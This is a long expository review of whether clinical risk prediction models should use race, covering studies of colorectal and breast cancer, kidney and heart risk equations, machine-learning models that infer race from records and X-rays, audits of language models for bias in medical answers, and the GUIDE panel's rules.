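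Ladin and colleagues report that Black patients would make up 31% of the prioritised group under the race-free model and 51% under the race-aware one. The second figure seems too high, because the prioritised group is a quarter of all patients, and 51% of that is almost 13% of all patients. If Black patients were about as common in these records as in the US population, nearly all of them would have to qualify. The figures may instead be the shares of Black patients who qualify under each model. On either reading, the race-free model leaves out many Black patients whose risk is above 10%.

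Ladin and colleagues defend the race term with the principle of "equal treatment for equal risk". Leaving race out follows a different principle, that people with the same recorded facts should get the same estimate. These principles conflict whenever a factor missing from the records raises one group's risk, as hardship did in the worked example.

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* tested the effect of omitting race from models that help doctors decide how closely to watch for the cancer's return. The researchers fitted one model with race and one without, using data on 4,230 Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. They assumed that doctors would closely follow anyone with a three-year risk above 5%. The table shows the share of recurrences in patients below that threshold, which doctors would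 be more likely to miss. It also shows each model's net benefit, the value of the recurrences caught minus the harm of unnecessary follow-up, as a percentage of the highest possible value.

| Patients | Cancer returned within 3 years | Missed, without race | Missed, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
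| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

Calibration improved most for Black patients. Without race, their slope of observed against predicted risk was 1.51, so the model underestimated risk among those most likely to relapse. Adding race lowered the slope to 1.09 and reduced the share of missed recurrences in all three minority groups, but those groups were small. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the race-aware model identified about ten more recurrences among minority patients, only one of them in a Black patient, and missed about ten more among White patients.

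Detecting these recurrences also meant closely following more people who did not need it. Among Black patients whose cancer did not return, the share above the threshold rose from 65.0% to 74.9% when race was included. Net benefit for Black patients was slightly higher without race, even though their predictions were better with it. Among Hispanic patients, following everybody closely would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than using either model. The researchers concluded that simply omitting race may lead to inappropriate care for minority patients, and described including it as a practical but short-term solution. Their calibration results support this conclusion better than their net benefit results do.

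### Correcting for poor records

A race term can also compensate for records that are less informative about one group than another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history, which doctors usually learn by asking patients. Patients may not know that a parent had cancer if they or their relatives have had little contact with doctors.

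A study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of them recruited at community health centres in the south-eastern United States, found that Black participants developed colorectal cancer slightly more often over ten years than White participants (1.5% compared with 1.3%). Fewer Black participants reported a family history of the disease (5.9% compared with 8.4%), and more said they did not know. White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of colorectal cancer, but among Black participants a reported family history was not associated with the disease (odds ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.72 to 1.29).

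A race-free model must give family history the same weight for everyone. In these data, family history raised the predicted odds by 26%, which was too little for White participants and too much for Black participants. The race-aware model had a separate weight for each group, and family history raised the odds by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. It also gave Black participants with no reported family history 38% higher odds than similar White participants. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk under the race-free model and 74.4% under the race-aware model. The area under the curve for Black participants rose only slightly, from 0.608 to 0.611.

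Missing family histories can explain only part of this. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people have a relative who had the cancer, that this raises their risk from 1% to 2%, and that doctors record only half of these histories in Black patients. Of the 95 Black patients without a recorded history, 5 have an affected relative, so the average risk among the 95 is 1.05%. That is only 5% higher than it would be with complete records, far less than the 38% difference in odds. The 5 patients with a recorded history would still have almost twice the risk of the others, so family history would remain a useful predictor.

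Other errors may have contributed, such as patients mistaking a relative's different cancer for colorectal cancer. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher underlying risk to several factors, including screening, access to care and the environment. Their results held after they added education, income and insurance to the model. Race therefore seems to have both adjusted the weight of an unreliable answer and stood in for unmeasured risks.

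Leaving race out may also hide differences in how other predictors relate to risk. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* describes separate models for European American and African American patients. Variable selection kept family history in the European American model but dropped it from the African American model. Race was not a significant predictor in the combined model. Adding a single race term to that model would have changed little, because the groups differed in how family history related to risk, not in their overall risk.

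### The argument that every group gains

The economist Charles Manski has made the most general case for using race. He concluded in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that race-free assessment "would harm patients of all races". Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani then gave a proof in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (2022).

Suppose a doctor must choose between treatments A and B for patients whose records differ only in race. A doctor who ignores race knows only these patients' average risk, and has to give all of them whichever treatment is better at that risk. A doctor who uses race knows the risk in each group and can choose separately for each. The second doctor can always make the same choice as the first, so no group does worse on average. If the other treatment is better for some group, that group does better. The average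 gain from using race is:

**gain = share of patients whose best treatment changes × average gain for each of them**

The proof applies to any variable that helps predict the illness, including a social category that is poorly measured in the records. If a direct measure of the underlying cause makes race uninformative, adding race does not improve the prediction, and there is no reason to keep the race term. Manski and colleagues give kidney equations that use cystatin C as an example.

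They also extend the argument to structural racism by adding an earlier period, in which society can pay to prevent illness. Prevention here includes medical care, minimum wages, environmental policy and laws against discrimination. These measures may be well worth their cost, but the doctor who later sees a patient has to treat the patient's current risk, and ignoring part of that risk does not undo its causes. Doctors can campaign for better prevention and still use race when they choose a treatment.

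Manski and colleagues think critics should have to explain why doctors may use a patient's other characteristics but not race, and why the social benefit of omitting race exceeds the harm to care. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski adds that there has been little research on how removing race changes the disparities critics object to. No one knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce those disparities.

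The evidence on whether removing race changes care is mixed. Black candidates received more transplants after kidney waiting times were corrected, but national birth patterns did not change after the new birth calculator appeared. Removing race can also reduce access to a treatment. Manski and colleagues cite a study of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors withhold when kidney function is too low. Race-adjusted kidney estimates had helped narrow the racial gap in its use, because more Black patients qualified for it.

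### What the critics answer

The health economist Briggs (2022) replied to Manski in *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*. Briggs finds it hard to dispute that the best decision uses every variable associated with the outcome, but objects that race is "not just another covariate" because it stands in for many other explanations, more often social than biological. This objection does not refute the proof, which already allows race to be a proxy, but it does raise the question of what else happens when medicine uses this proxy.

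Critics quoted in The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine* think that doctors who use race legitimize the idea that races are real divisions of humanity, and that this idea then spreads beyond medicine. Manski and Mullahy responded that doctors will need to use race only until researchers can measure the factors it stands in for, such as exposure to pollution.

The proof covers only the decision about the patient in front of the doctor. If a race term also leads doctors to accept a disparity as natural, or leads patients to distrust their doctors, those harms count against the gain. Researchers can calculate the gain, but nobody has measured the harms. The harms are plausible, though Ladin and colleagues know of no direct evidence that race terms undermine trust.

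The critics' other answer is label bias, meaning that the outcome recorded in the data differs systematically from the illness itself. Manski and colleagues rule this out by assumption. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups develop a disease, but doctors diagnose every case in group A and only 60% of cases in group B. A race-aware model will predict 10% for A and 6% for B, which matches the diagnoses but understates the risk of disease in B. If doctors treat anyone above 8%, nobody in group B gets treatment. A race-free model fits the diagnoses less well but predicts disease more accurately. In a population that is four-fifths A, it predicts 9.2% for everybody, so both groups get treatment.

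In the diabetes example, the same fault would strengthen the case for including race. If doctors miss diabetes more often in Black patients, the true difference in risk is greater than 35%, and even the race-aware model underestimates it.

### How much a better prediction is worth

The proof shows that, under its assumptions, using race cannot lower the average benefit, but not how large the gain is. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) calculated the gain for three diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*.

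They count the benefit of treating someone who has or will get the disease as 1 unit. Treating anybody also has a cost, c, which covers side effects, money and time. A patient with risk r therefore gains r − c on average from treatment. Treatment is worthwhile if r is greater than c, so the best treatment threshold is c itself. A patient exactly at the threshold gains nothing on average and has no reason to prefer treatment or no treatment. For everyone else:

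**loss from a wrong decision = distance between the patient's true risk and the threshold**

The table applies this to four invented patients and the 7.5% threshold for statins, assuming that the race-aware estimates are correct.

| Patient | Race-free estimate | True risk | Does the decision change? | Gain from using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.0% | No, neither model recommends a statin | 0 |
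| 2 | 6.8% | 8.3% | Yes, from no statin to a statin | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 7.9% | 7.2% | Yes, from a statin to no statin | 0.3 points |
| 4 | 15.0% | 20.0% | No, both models recommend a statin | 0 |

The race-free model makes its largest error for patient 4, who gets a statin anyway. The choice of model changes treatment for patients 2 and 3, but both are so close to the threshold that the change matters little. If a population of 10,000 included 100 people like patient 2 and 100 like patient 3, and no other decisions changed, the total gain would be 100 × 0.008 + 100 × 0.003, or 1.1 units. That is about the same as treating one more person who would otherwise have had a heart attack or stroke, without any downside.

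Coots and colleagues made race-free versions of existing race-aware models by averaging each person's estimates across the racial groups, weighted by how common each group was among people who shared that person's other characteristics. The race-free versions underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. Even so, the gains from using race were small.

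| Decision | Threshold | Same decision with either model | Benefit of the race-free model, per 10,000 people | Additional benefit from using race, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Dividing the gain by the number of changed decisions shows how close these patients were to the threshold. For statins, the decision changed for about 200 of every 10,000 people, who gained an average of 1 percentage point. The average gain was about 0.35 points for lung scans and about 0.16 for breast cancer drugs.

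Minority groups gained more than the average, though no group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people. Black people benefited most for heart disease, Hispanic people for lung cancer and Asian people for breast cancer. The gains look larger across a whole country, since two units per 10,000 people would total 20,000 units among 100 million adults.

In their review of health algorithms, Coots and colleagues repeated the comparison for diabetes screening, using two simple models based on age and weight for height, one of which also included race. The models gave the same recommendation to 94% of people, and including race raised the total benefit by 0.2%. This result is for an ordinary blood test that doctors can offer to anyone, unlike a prevention programme with limited places.

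### Weak points in the calculation

The heart disease result assumes that the Pooled Cohort Equations are correct, though they greatly overestimated risk among veterans. If they also exaggerate risk for people near the threshold, the calculation measures the loss from leaving race out against an incorrect benchmark. The result also assumes that detecting the disease benefits everyone equally. Coots and colleagues got similar results when they let the benefit vary with age, but they note that including race could be more valuable if the benefit of treatment differs substantially between groups.

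The most important assumption is that guidelines set the threshold at the right level. If statins are worthwhile at a risk of 3%, the threshold some cardiologists favour, then patient 2, whose true risk is 8.3%, loses 5.3 points rather than 0.8 by missing a statin. Accurate predictions are more valuable when doctors use a threshold that is too high or too low.

Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, used data from 931,186 women to test what happens when race is removed from a model that estimates the six-year risk of advanced breast cancer. The model helps women decide how often to have mammograms and whether to have additional scans. Among women who had a mammogram every year, the race-free version underestimated the number of advanced cancers in Black women, predicting only 61% of the actual number, and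 overestimated it in Asian women, predicting 128%.

Removing race from the model reduced the share of Black women with advanced cancer whose estimated risk had been intermediate or high from 75.3% to 47.5%. Among Asian women, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7%, but advanced cancer was much rarer in that group. The model ranked women by risk almost as well without race, with an area under the curve of 0.677 compared with 0.682, and it ranked Black women very slightly better.

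The race-aware model found more cancers in Black women largely by putting more of them in the higher risk categories. It rated 58.5% of Black women at intermediate or high risk, compared with 24.1% for the race-free model. The published figures imply that roughly 45 to 50 of every 10,000 Black women develop advanced cancer within six years. The race-aware model identifies about 13 more of these women by adding about 3,400 women to the higher categories. About 0.4% of the added women therefore develop advanced cancer, which is close to the model's 0.38% cut-off for intermediate risk.

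If additional screening were worthwhile only above that cut-off, the 13 cancers would barely justify the additional tests, false alarms and biopsies. But the developers chose the cut-off to separate the riskiest quarter of women from the rest, without weighing benefits against harms. If additional screening is worthwhile for any woman with a risk above 0.2%, using race at the existing cut-off would gain about 6 units per 10,000 Black women, more than the population-wide gain in any of the three examples above. Kerlikowske and colleagues favour keeping race because more Black women with advanced cancer could then get additional screening, but acknowledge that a smaller number of Asian women would be worse off.

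In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found that changing many decisions made almost no difference to patients. They studied a calculator for urinary infections in feverish children under two, which doctors use to decide whether to collect urine through an uncomfortable catheter. In 2022 the calculator's developers replaced race with the child's history of urinary infections and the length of the fever.

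The new version changed the recommendation for 77 of 292 children. Among the 112 Black children, 27 would newly get a catheter and 7 no longer would. Among the 180 others, 8 would newly get one and 35 no longer would. The new version came closer to giving Black children with infections the same chance of a test as other children with infections. But the average value of the outcomes was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new, on a scale where higher is better, and chance could easily explain the difference.

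Anderson and colleagues valued outcomes by what an insurer or patient would pay, which may give too little weight to a child's discomfort. They also tested replacing race with two useful variables, which harms patients less than deleting it. Still, their results support the finding that large changes in recommendations can have small consequences when most of the affected patients are near the threshold.

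### When treatment is scarce

The calculation changes when there is not enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. A hospital then has to set its cut-off by how many patients it can treat, and people just below it miss out on treatment that would have helped them.

Coots and colleagues imagined a shortage in which only people with a heart risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could get statins. Using race then gained Black people about 80 units per 10,000, on top of the 533 they would get with the race-free model. Suppose one statin prescription is left for two patients. The Black patient has a true risk of 14% but a race-free estimate of 11%, and the White patient has a true risk of 11% but a race-free estimate of 12.5%. Under the race-free model, the White patient gets the statin and gains 3.5 points (11% minus 7.5%). Under the race-aware model, the Black patient gets it and gains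 6.5 points. If statins were plentiful, both patients would get one under either model.

The total gain from using race in this case is 3 points, but the White patient loses 3.5. The proof that no group does worse assumes that treating one patient does not affect another, so it fails when treatment is scarce. A race-aware model can still produce the most benefit overall, but it does so by moving treatment from some people to others, and accuracy alone does not determine whether that is fair.

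Ladin and colleagues call a decision polar when everyone wants the same decision. A patient waiting for a kidney, for example, benefits from any estimate that moves them up the list, even an inaccurate one. A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy instead benefits from an accurate estimate, since an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer would both harm him. *Predictably unequal* argues that much of the reluctance to use race in medicine comes from applying worries about polar decisions, such as who gets a loan or goes to prison, to decisions that patients make for themselves.

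However, some of the most disputed race terms in medicine affected polar decisions, where patients compete for limited places. The kidney equation and the heart failure score made Black patients look healthier, so race worked against them in these decisions. In the statin example, race works in their favour because their estimated risk is higher. Scarcity increases both the benefit of a correct race term and the harm of an incorrect one.

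During the COVID-19 pandemic, some US states used race in formulas for deciding who should get scarce antiviral drugs and antibody treatments first. The formulas gave priority to groups with a higher risk of serious illness, and Ladin and colleagues think this can help both to treat people at equal risk equally and to achieve the greatest overall benefit.

The same prediction error can do more harm when supplies are short. If the diabetes prevention programme had room for everyone who would benefit, a Black patient whom the race-free model wrongly placed just below the threshold would lose little by missing it. If it had room for only a quarter of them, the same error could deny that patient a worthwhile place, which would go to someone at lower risk.

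## Machine-learning models that infer race without a race variable

The diabetes model in the previous section had ten variables, and leaving race out clearly changed its predictions. A machine-learning program that reads a whole medical record or an X-ray may have thousands of inputs, many of them associated with race, so it may still predict different risks for different racial groups after its developers delete the race field. Researchers call relying on deletion "fairness through unawareness", and Were and colleagues warn that using it alone can make a model less fair.

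### How weak clues add up

In a segregated country, a patient's postcode, insurance, language and the tests their doctors order are all weak clues to their race, but a model can combine them. Suppose the developers in the earlier worked example delete the race variable, have no data on hardship, and keep three facts about the 800 people in group A and the 200 in group B.

| Fact | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
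|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in certain postcodes | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Has public insurance | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Has no record of a routine blood test | 20% | 40% | 2 |

Without these facts, the odds that a patient belongs to group B are 1 to 4. If the facts are unrelated to one another within each group, a patient with all three has odds 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 times higher, or 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance. A patient with none of them has a 6% chance. Suppose the facts also have no other connection with the disease. A model that fits the data well will then predict:

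**risk = 7% + 4 points × chance that the patient is in group B**

The model predicts 10% for the patient with all three facts and 7.2% for the patient with none. Although the model has no race term, the first patient's prediction still includes three quarters of the old race term. So does the prediction for a patient in group A with the same three facts.

In practice, these facts would also be clues to hardship, the real cause in the example. A model that used them to infer hardship would be more accurate for people in both groups. It is hard to tell from outside whether a model is inferring race or hardship, because both uses raise the predictions for the same postcodes.

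Gaps in a patient's record can also be clues. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, report that poorer patients get fewer diagnostic tests and more often receive care at several institutions, which may keep separate records. A model that uses only one hospital's records cannot distinguish a patient who has never had heart failure from one whose heart failure was recorded only at another hospital, so it will give the second patient a lower risk than it would if the heart failure were in its data.

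Even vital signs contain some information about race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. A model that used only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen predicted their recorded race with an area under the curve of 0.74.

Much of the signal about race came from the pulse oximeter. Its median reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, although direct measurements of blood oxygen were almost the same (97.6% and 97.4%). The area under the curve was 0.72 with oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, and 0.60 when direct measurements replaced the oximeter readings. How often staff took the measurements predicted race only slightly better than chance (0.57), perhaps because staff routinely check every intensive-care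 patient's vital signs.

### Race in X-rays

In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that image-analysis models could identify patients' recorded race from X-rays and other scans, which doctors cannot do. The models still worked on cropped or degraded images and on scans from other hospitals, as *When algorithms infer gender* reports.

Later researchers looked for the source of the signal. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes a 2023 study that identified race from the distribution of grey shades alone, and a 2024 study that traced much of the signal to technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray. Hospital staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from the front, and other patients standing up, from behind. If one group arrives at hospital sicker, its X-rays will differ for that reason alone. *RadDiff*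 (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, also attributed race prediction largely to non-biological differences between the images.

X-rays may also reflect social conditions. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) found that a model could predict patients' insurance type with an area under the curve of 0.70. The model focused on bone edges and joints, however, so it may have been estimating age. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) got about the same result from X-rays with no sign of disease, and judged that age, race and sex were unlikely to explain it. They did not identify the visible feature responsible.

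A model that could identify race does not necessarily use it when diagnosing disease. According to Sutariya and Petersen, one well-known study found that X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients, but such gaps tend to disappear after researchers adjust for age, sex and how common each disease is. Other researchers found that models trained to diagnose a single disease contained about as much information about race as a model trained on ordinary photographs, so learning to diagnose had added little. They found more in a general-purpose X-ray model.

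Sutariya and Petersen then tested whether developers could suppress the signal. They trained a network to detect disease on X-rays from one collection and tested it on another. To measure how much information about race remained, they froze the network and trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal features. They repeated this after cropping each image to a rectangle around the lungs, after blanking out everything outside the lungs and their edges, and after adjusting the contrast. The table gives areas under the curve for the second collection, and the average difference between racial groups in how well the network detected disease.

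| Preparation | Predicting race | Detecting disease | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blanking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which reduced the information about race with almost no loss in detecting disease. Blanking removed the most information about race but left the difference in performance between groups as large as before, while adjusting the contrast removed none and made the difference slightly smaller. The amount of racial information in a model is therefore a poor guide to how unequally the model performs. On the original collection, none of the methods made race much harder to predict.

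In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, cropping scans tightly around the heart reduced the accuracy of race identification almost to chance. Models that outline the heart performed more equally for Black and White people after training on the cropped scans, but some inequality remained.

Some models learn to use race as a shortcut. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) describes models that detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. When researchers deliberately unbalanced the training data by sex or race, the models learned to rely on those attributes, although the effect was weaker for race. By contrast, *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* compared a model that uses pathology reports to identify where a cancer began with a model that predicts race from the same reports, and found that the two relied on largely different features. Removing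 the shared features changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in the three largest racial groups.

### Predicting emergency admissions with and without race

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a race input adds to a model that already has many other inputs. The researchers used 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. One neural network predicted admission from age, sex, vital signs, urgency, time and mode of arrival, and the words describing the patient's complaint. A second had the same inputs plus race. They trained each network 50 times and averaged the results, so that chance differences in training would not be mistaken for effects of race.

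| Group | Actually admitted | Average change in prediction after adding race | Admissions identified without race | Admissions identified with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | +1.9 points | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Black | 28.4% | −3.1 points | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | −5.0 points | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 points | 58.0% | 54.5% |

Overall accuracy was 76.8% for both networks. When the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients in a version of the data with equal numbers from each group, the shifts almost vanished, so the network was responding to the label.

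The gap in admission rates between Black and White patients was about 15 percentage points, and adding race to the network widened the predicted gap by 5. If the race-aware network matched each group's average, the race-free network had already predicted a gap of about 10 points. It could have predicted this gap without inferring race, because White patients may have been older or sicker and the network had data on both age and urgency.

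Licoppe and colleagues emphasise that adding race made the network miss more admissions of Black and Hispanic patients. Among the Black patients in the test data, the race-aware network missed about 735 more of the 7,113 whom doctors admitted, but it also correctly predicted that about 774 more of the 17,960 who were not admitted would go home. Lowering any group's predictions while keeping the cut-off fixed will have both effects, so the missed admissions alone do not show that the race-aware network was worse.

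The stronger objection is that the labels may be biased, because doctors decide whom to admit and patients can refuse. If doctors admitted Black patients less readily than equally ill White patients, the race-aware network learned to predict that practice, and some patients whose discharge it predicted correctly needed to be admitted. If Black patients instead came to the emergency department with milder problems because they had no regular doctor, its lower predictions for them were right.

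Licoppe and colleagues think race is probably a proxy for unmeasured social conditions and unequal treatment, and that it may be better used to audit such models than as an input. Their data lacked income, education and housing, and their insurance records were incomplete, so they could not test this interpretation. Auditors need to know patients' race whatever causes the gap between racial groups.

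### Race adjustments in language models

Language models learn from medical text, which includes decades of articles that recommend race adjustments. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each, and every model repeated some discredited race-based medicine.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured such an adjustment by inventing 20,000 patients with random combinations of age, sex, creatinine and race. They asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function, then fitted the old kidney equation to the answers. Because they assigned race at random, the race term in the fitted equation measured only how the word "Black" changed the answer, not the effects of poverty or other differences among real patients.

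| Source of the estimates | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Abandoned 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1.008 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's multiplier would raise a Black patient's estimated kidney function from 18 to 22.1, above the transplant threshold of 20. Han and colleagues also found that the models adjusted their estimates of lung function for race. All three models are several generations old, so the numbers do not describe current products, but the same test would work on any model.

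### Changing only the patient's race or income

Other researchers give a model the same case several times and change only the description of the patient. The largest such test, by Omar and colleagues (2025), collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models, using 1,000 emergency cases and 32 patient descriptions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black or homeless, and more often recommended advanced scans for those described as having high incomes.

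Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten freely downloadable models on 352 children's emergency visits. Each model rated urgency from 1 to 5, first from the clinical facts and then with one added phrase. The researchers instructed the models to ignore race, income and housing. The table shows how often a phrase changed the rating given by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

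| Added phrase | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 16.2% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 11.7% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Arrived on a weekday in the daytime | 19.9% | 16.5% | 3.4% |

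The model changed its urgency rating for 19% of children when they were described as Black, 15.9% when they were described as White, and 19.9% when they were described as arriving on a weekday. It was sensitive to almost any extra text. The difference between "Black" and "White" is about 11 of the 352 children. Housing and income had much clearer effects, because they moved the ratings in opposite directions. Given identical symptoms, the model rated homeless children as more urgent and well-housed children as less urgent.

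Larger models were not always more consistent. Across all the added phrases, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its rating 41% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen2.5-7B. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B further on about 117,000 triage cases, it changed 5% of its ratings. But nurses had assigned the urgency levels in those cases, so consistent ratings could still reproduce any bias in the nurses' decisions.

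Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 56 pain cases, the patient was a man or woman from one of four racial groups. Some prompts stated race and sex, while others gave only a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington, because models trained to be careful about race might answer differently when the prompt doesn't state it.

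None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings were all under one point on a ten-point scale. Results for strong opioids were less precise, and differences of about 20 percentage points could not be ruled out in the smaller of the two studies. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

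The two 2026 tests used short, tidy cases and did not include the leading companies' strongest current models. Together with Omar and colleagues' results, they suggest that the effect of race varies with the model and task, and that social circumstances can have a larger effect. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or drug use led to harmful changes, but mentions of race, language and insurance did not. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that income, insurance, sex and ethnicity were among the main sources of bias.

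Patients also reveal their background through the way they speak. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models became less accurate when patients described an illness in their own voices, even though no description stated a race or an income. A test that changes only a demographic label would miss this loss of accuracy.

### Why a hidden signal is harder to challenge

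The old kidney equation had an explicit race coefficient, 1.159. Its developers had to give a reason for it, and any reader could ask for the evidence and calculate its effect on a patient. A neural network that infers race has no single coefficient to examine, because the signal is spread across thousands of weights. Its documentation can truthfully state that race is not an input, so a racial gap in its predictions seems to come entirely from each patient's own clinical facts.

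The size of the adjustment also varies from person to person. An explicit race term applies the same adjustment to all Black patients, whereas the model in the example above adjusts most for patients whose records resemble those of a typical Black patient. A Black patient in a wealthy suburb may therefore get almost no adjustment, while a White patient in a mainly Black district may get nearly all of it, and neither would be able to find out.

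Gichoya and colleagues warned that radiologists would not recognise a model's race-specific errors, because they usually do not know the patient's race and cannot see it in the image. Tools that rank a model's inputs by importance may not help much in finding such errors. In Licoppe and colleagues' study, such a tool ranked race as only modestly important, although adding race reduced the share of Black patients' admissions that the network identified by 10 percentage points. If a model inferred race from postcodes and medical complaints, the tool would attribute the effect to those inputs instead.

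### Auditing a model that has no race term

Auditors can still compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients in each racial group. This calibration check requires no knowledge of how the model works, and it would have shown that the race-free admissions network predicted too many admissions of Hispanic patients. But it cannot detect label bias like that of the algorithm that predicted the cost of care, so auditors also need a more direct measure of illness, such as a blood test or later deaths.

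Another check is to change one attribute at a time, as in the tests of language models. The results mean little without a noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer to an identical question. Young and Matthews cite a study of a clinical AI agent that changed its decision in 8.7% of identical repeats, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned caution with controlled drugs. If such a model changed 18% of its opioid decisions when a patient's race changed, that would not be evidence of bias. Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group, reporting the noise floor and testing every version and setting that a hospital uses.

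An auditor cannot test an X-ray model by changing only the patient's race, because nobody can alter the signs of race in an image without altering the rest of it. The test is also difficult with hospital records when race is not an input, because the auditor would have to change the postcode, insurer and language instead, and decide which of these count as part of race.

Auditors can also test whether social conditions account for the signal by comparing the model's predictions for equally ill Black and White patients, then adjusting for income, insurance, education and neighbourhood. If the racial difference disappears, the model was probably responding to those conditions, and its developers could use them directly. One model of deaths in hospital, cited by Were and colleagues, became more accurate for Black patients after its developers added information such as income, education and language.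 If a racial difference remains after the adjustment, measurement error in the social data may explain it.

Hospitals usually buy these models and cannot inspect the training data. Runquist (2026) urges them in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* to audit products for fairness before buying and to demand openness from sellers. Hospitals also need accurate records of their patients' race, even if the model never uses them, because errors in those records mix the groups together and can make a model look fairer than it is.

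## Deciding whether a model should use race

Hospitals and model developers need a rule for cases where including race improves a model's predictions but nobody knows what race is a proxy for. Several groups have proposed or adopted such rules since 2020. The groups disagree mainly about how much it should matter that the cause is unknown.

Vyas and colleagues propose the strictest rule, which allows adjusting for race only when a plausible causal mechanism explains the difference between groups. Few race terms would meet this rule, because developers seldom know why the groups differ. Manski and colleagues take the opposite view, that doctors should use any variable that improves the prediction, regardless of why it does. Most other rules fall between these two.

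### The GUIDE panel's rules

The best-known middle position is GUIDE, the guidance that Ladin and colleagues published in 2024. Its 14 experts included clinicians, statisticians, ethicists and lawyers. They met five times by video between November 2020 and November 2021 and voted anonymously on each statement. The final list has 31 statements, each approved by at least 75% of those voting. The organisers also ran two focus groups with patients.

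The panel objected in general to using race in prediction models but declined to recommend removing it from all of them. It saw a conflict between two principles of anti-discrimination law. Anticlassification forbids decisions based on a protected trait such as race, and antisubordination forbids decisions that leave a disadvantaged group worse off. A diabetes model that omits race but misses high-risk Black patients satisfies only the first principle.

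GUIDE gives different recommendations for different kinds of decisions. When a patient wants the most accurate estimate, as in deciding on a prostate biopsy, developers may include race only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other obtainable facts, and large enough to change the decision for some patients. When a model is used to ration care, whether to include race should depend mainly on whether this would reduce disparities.

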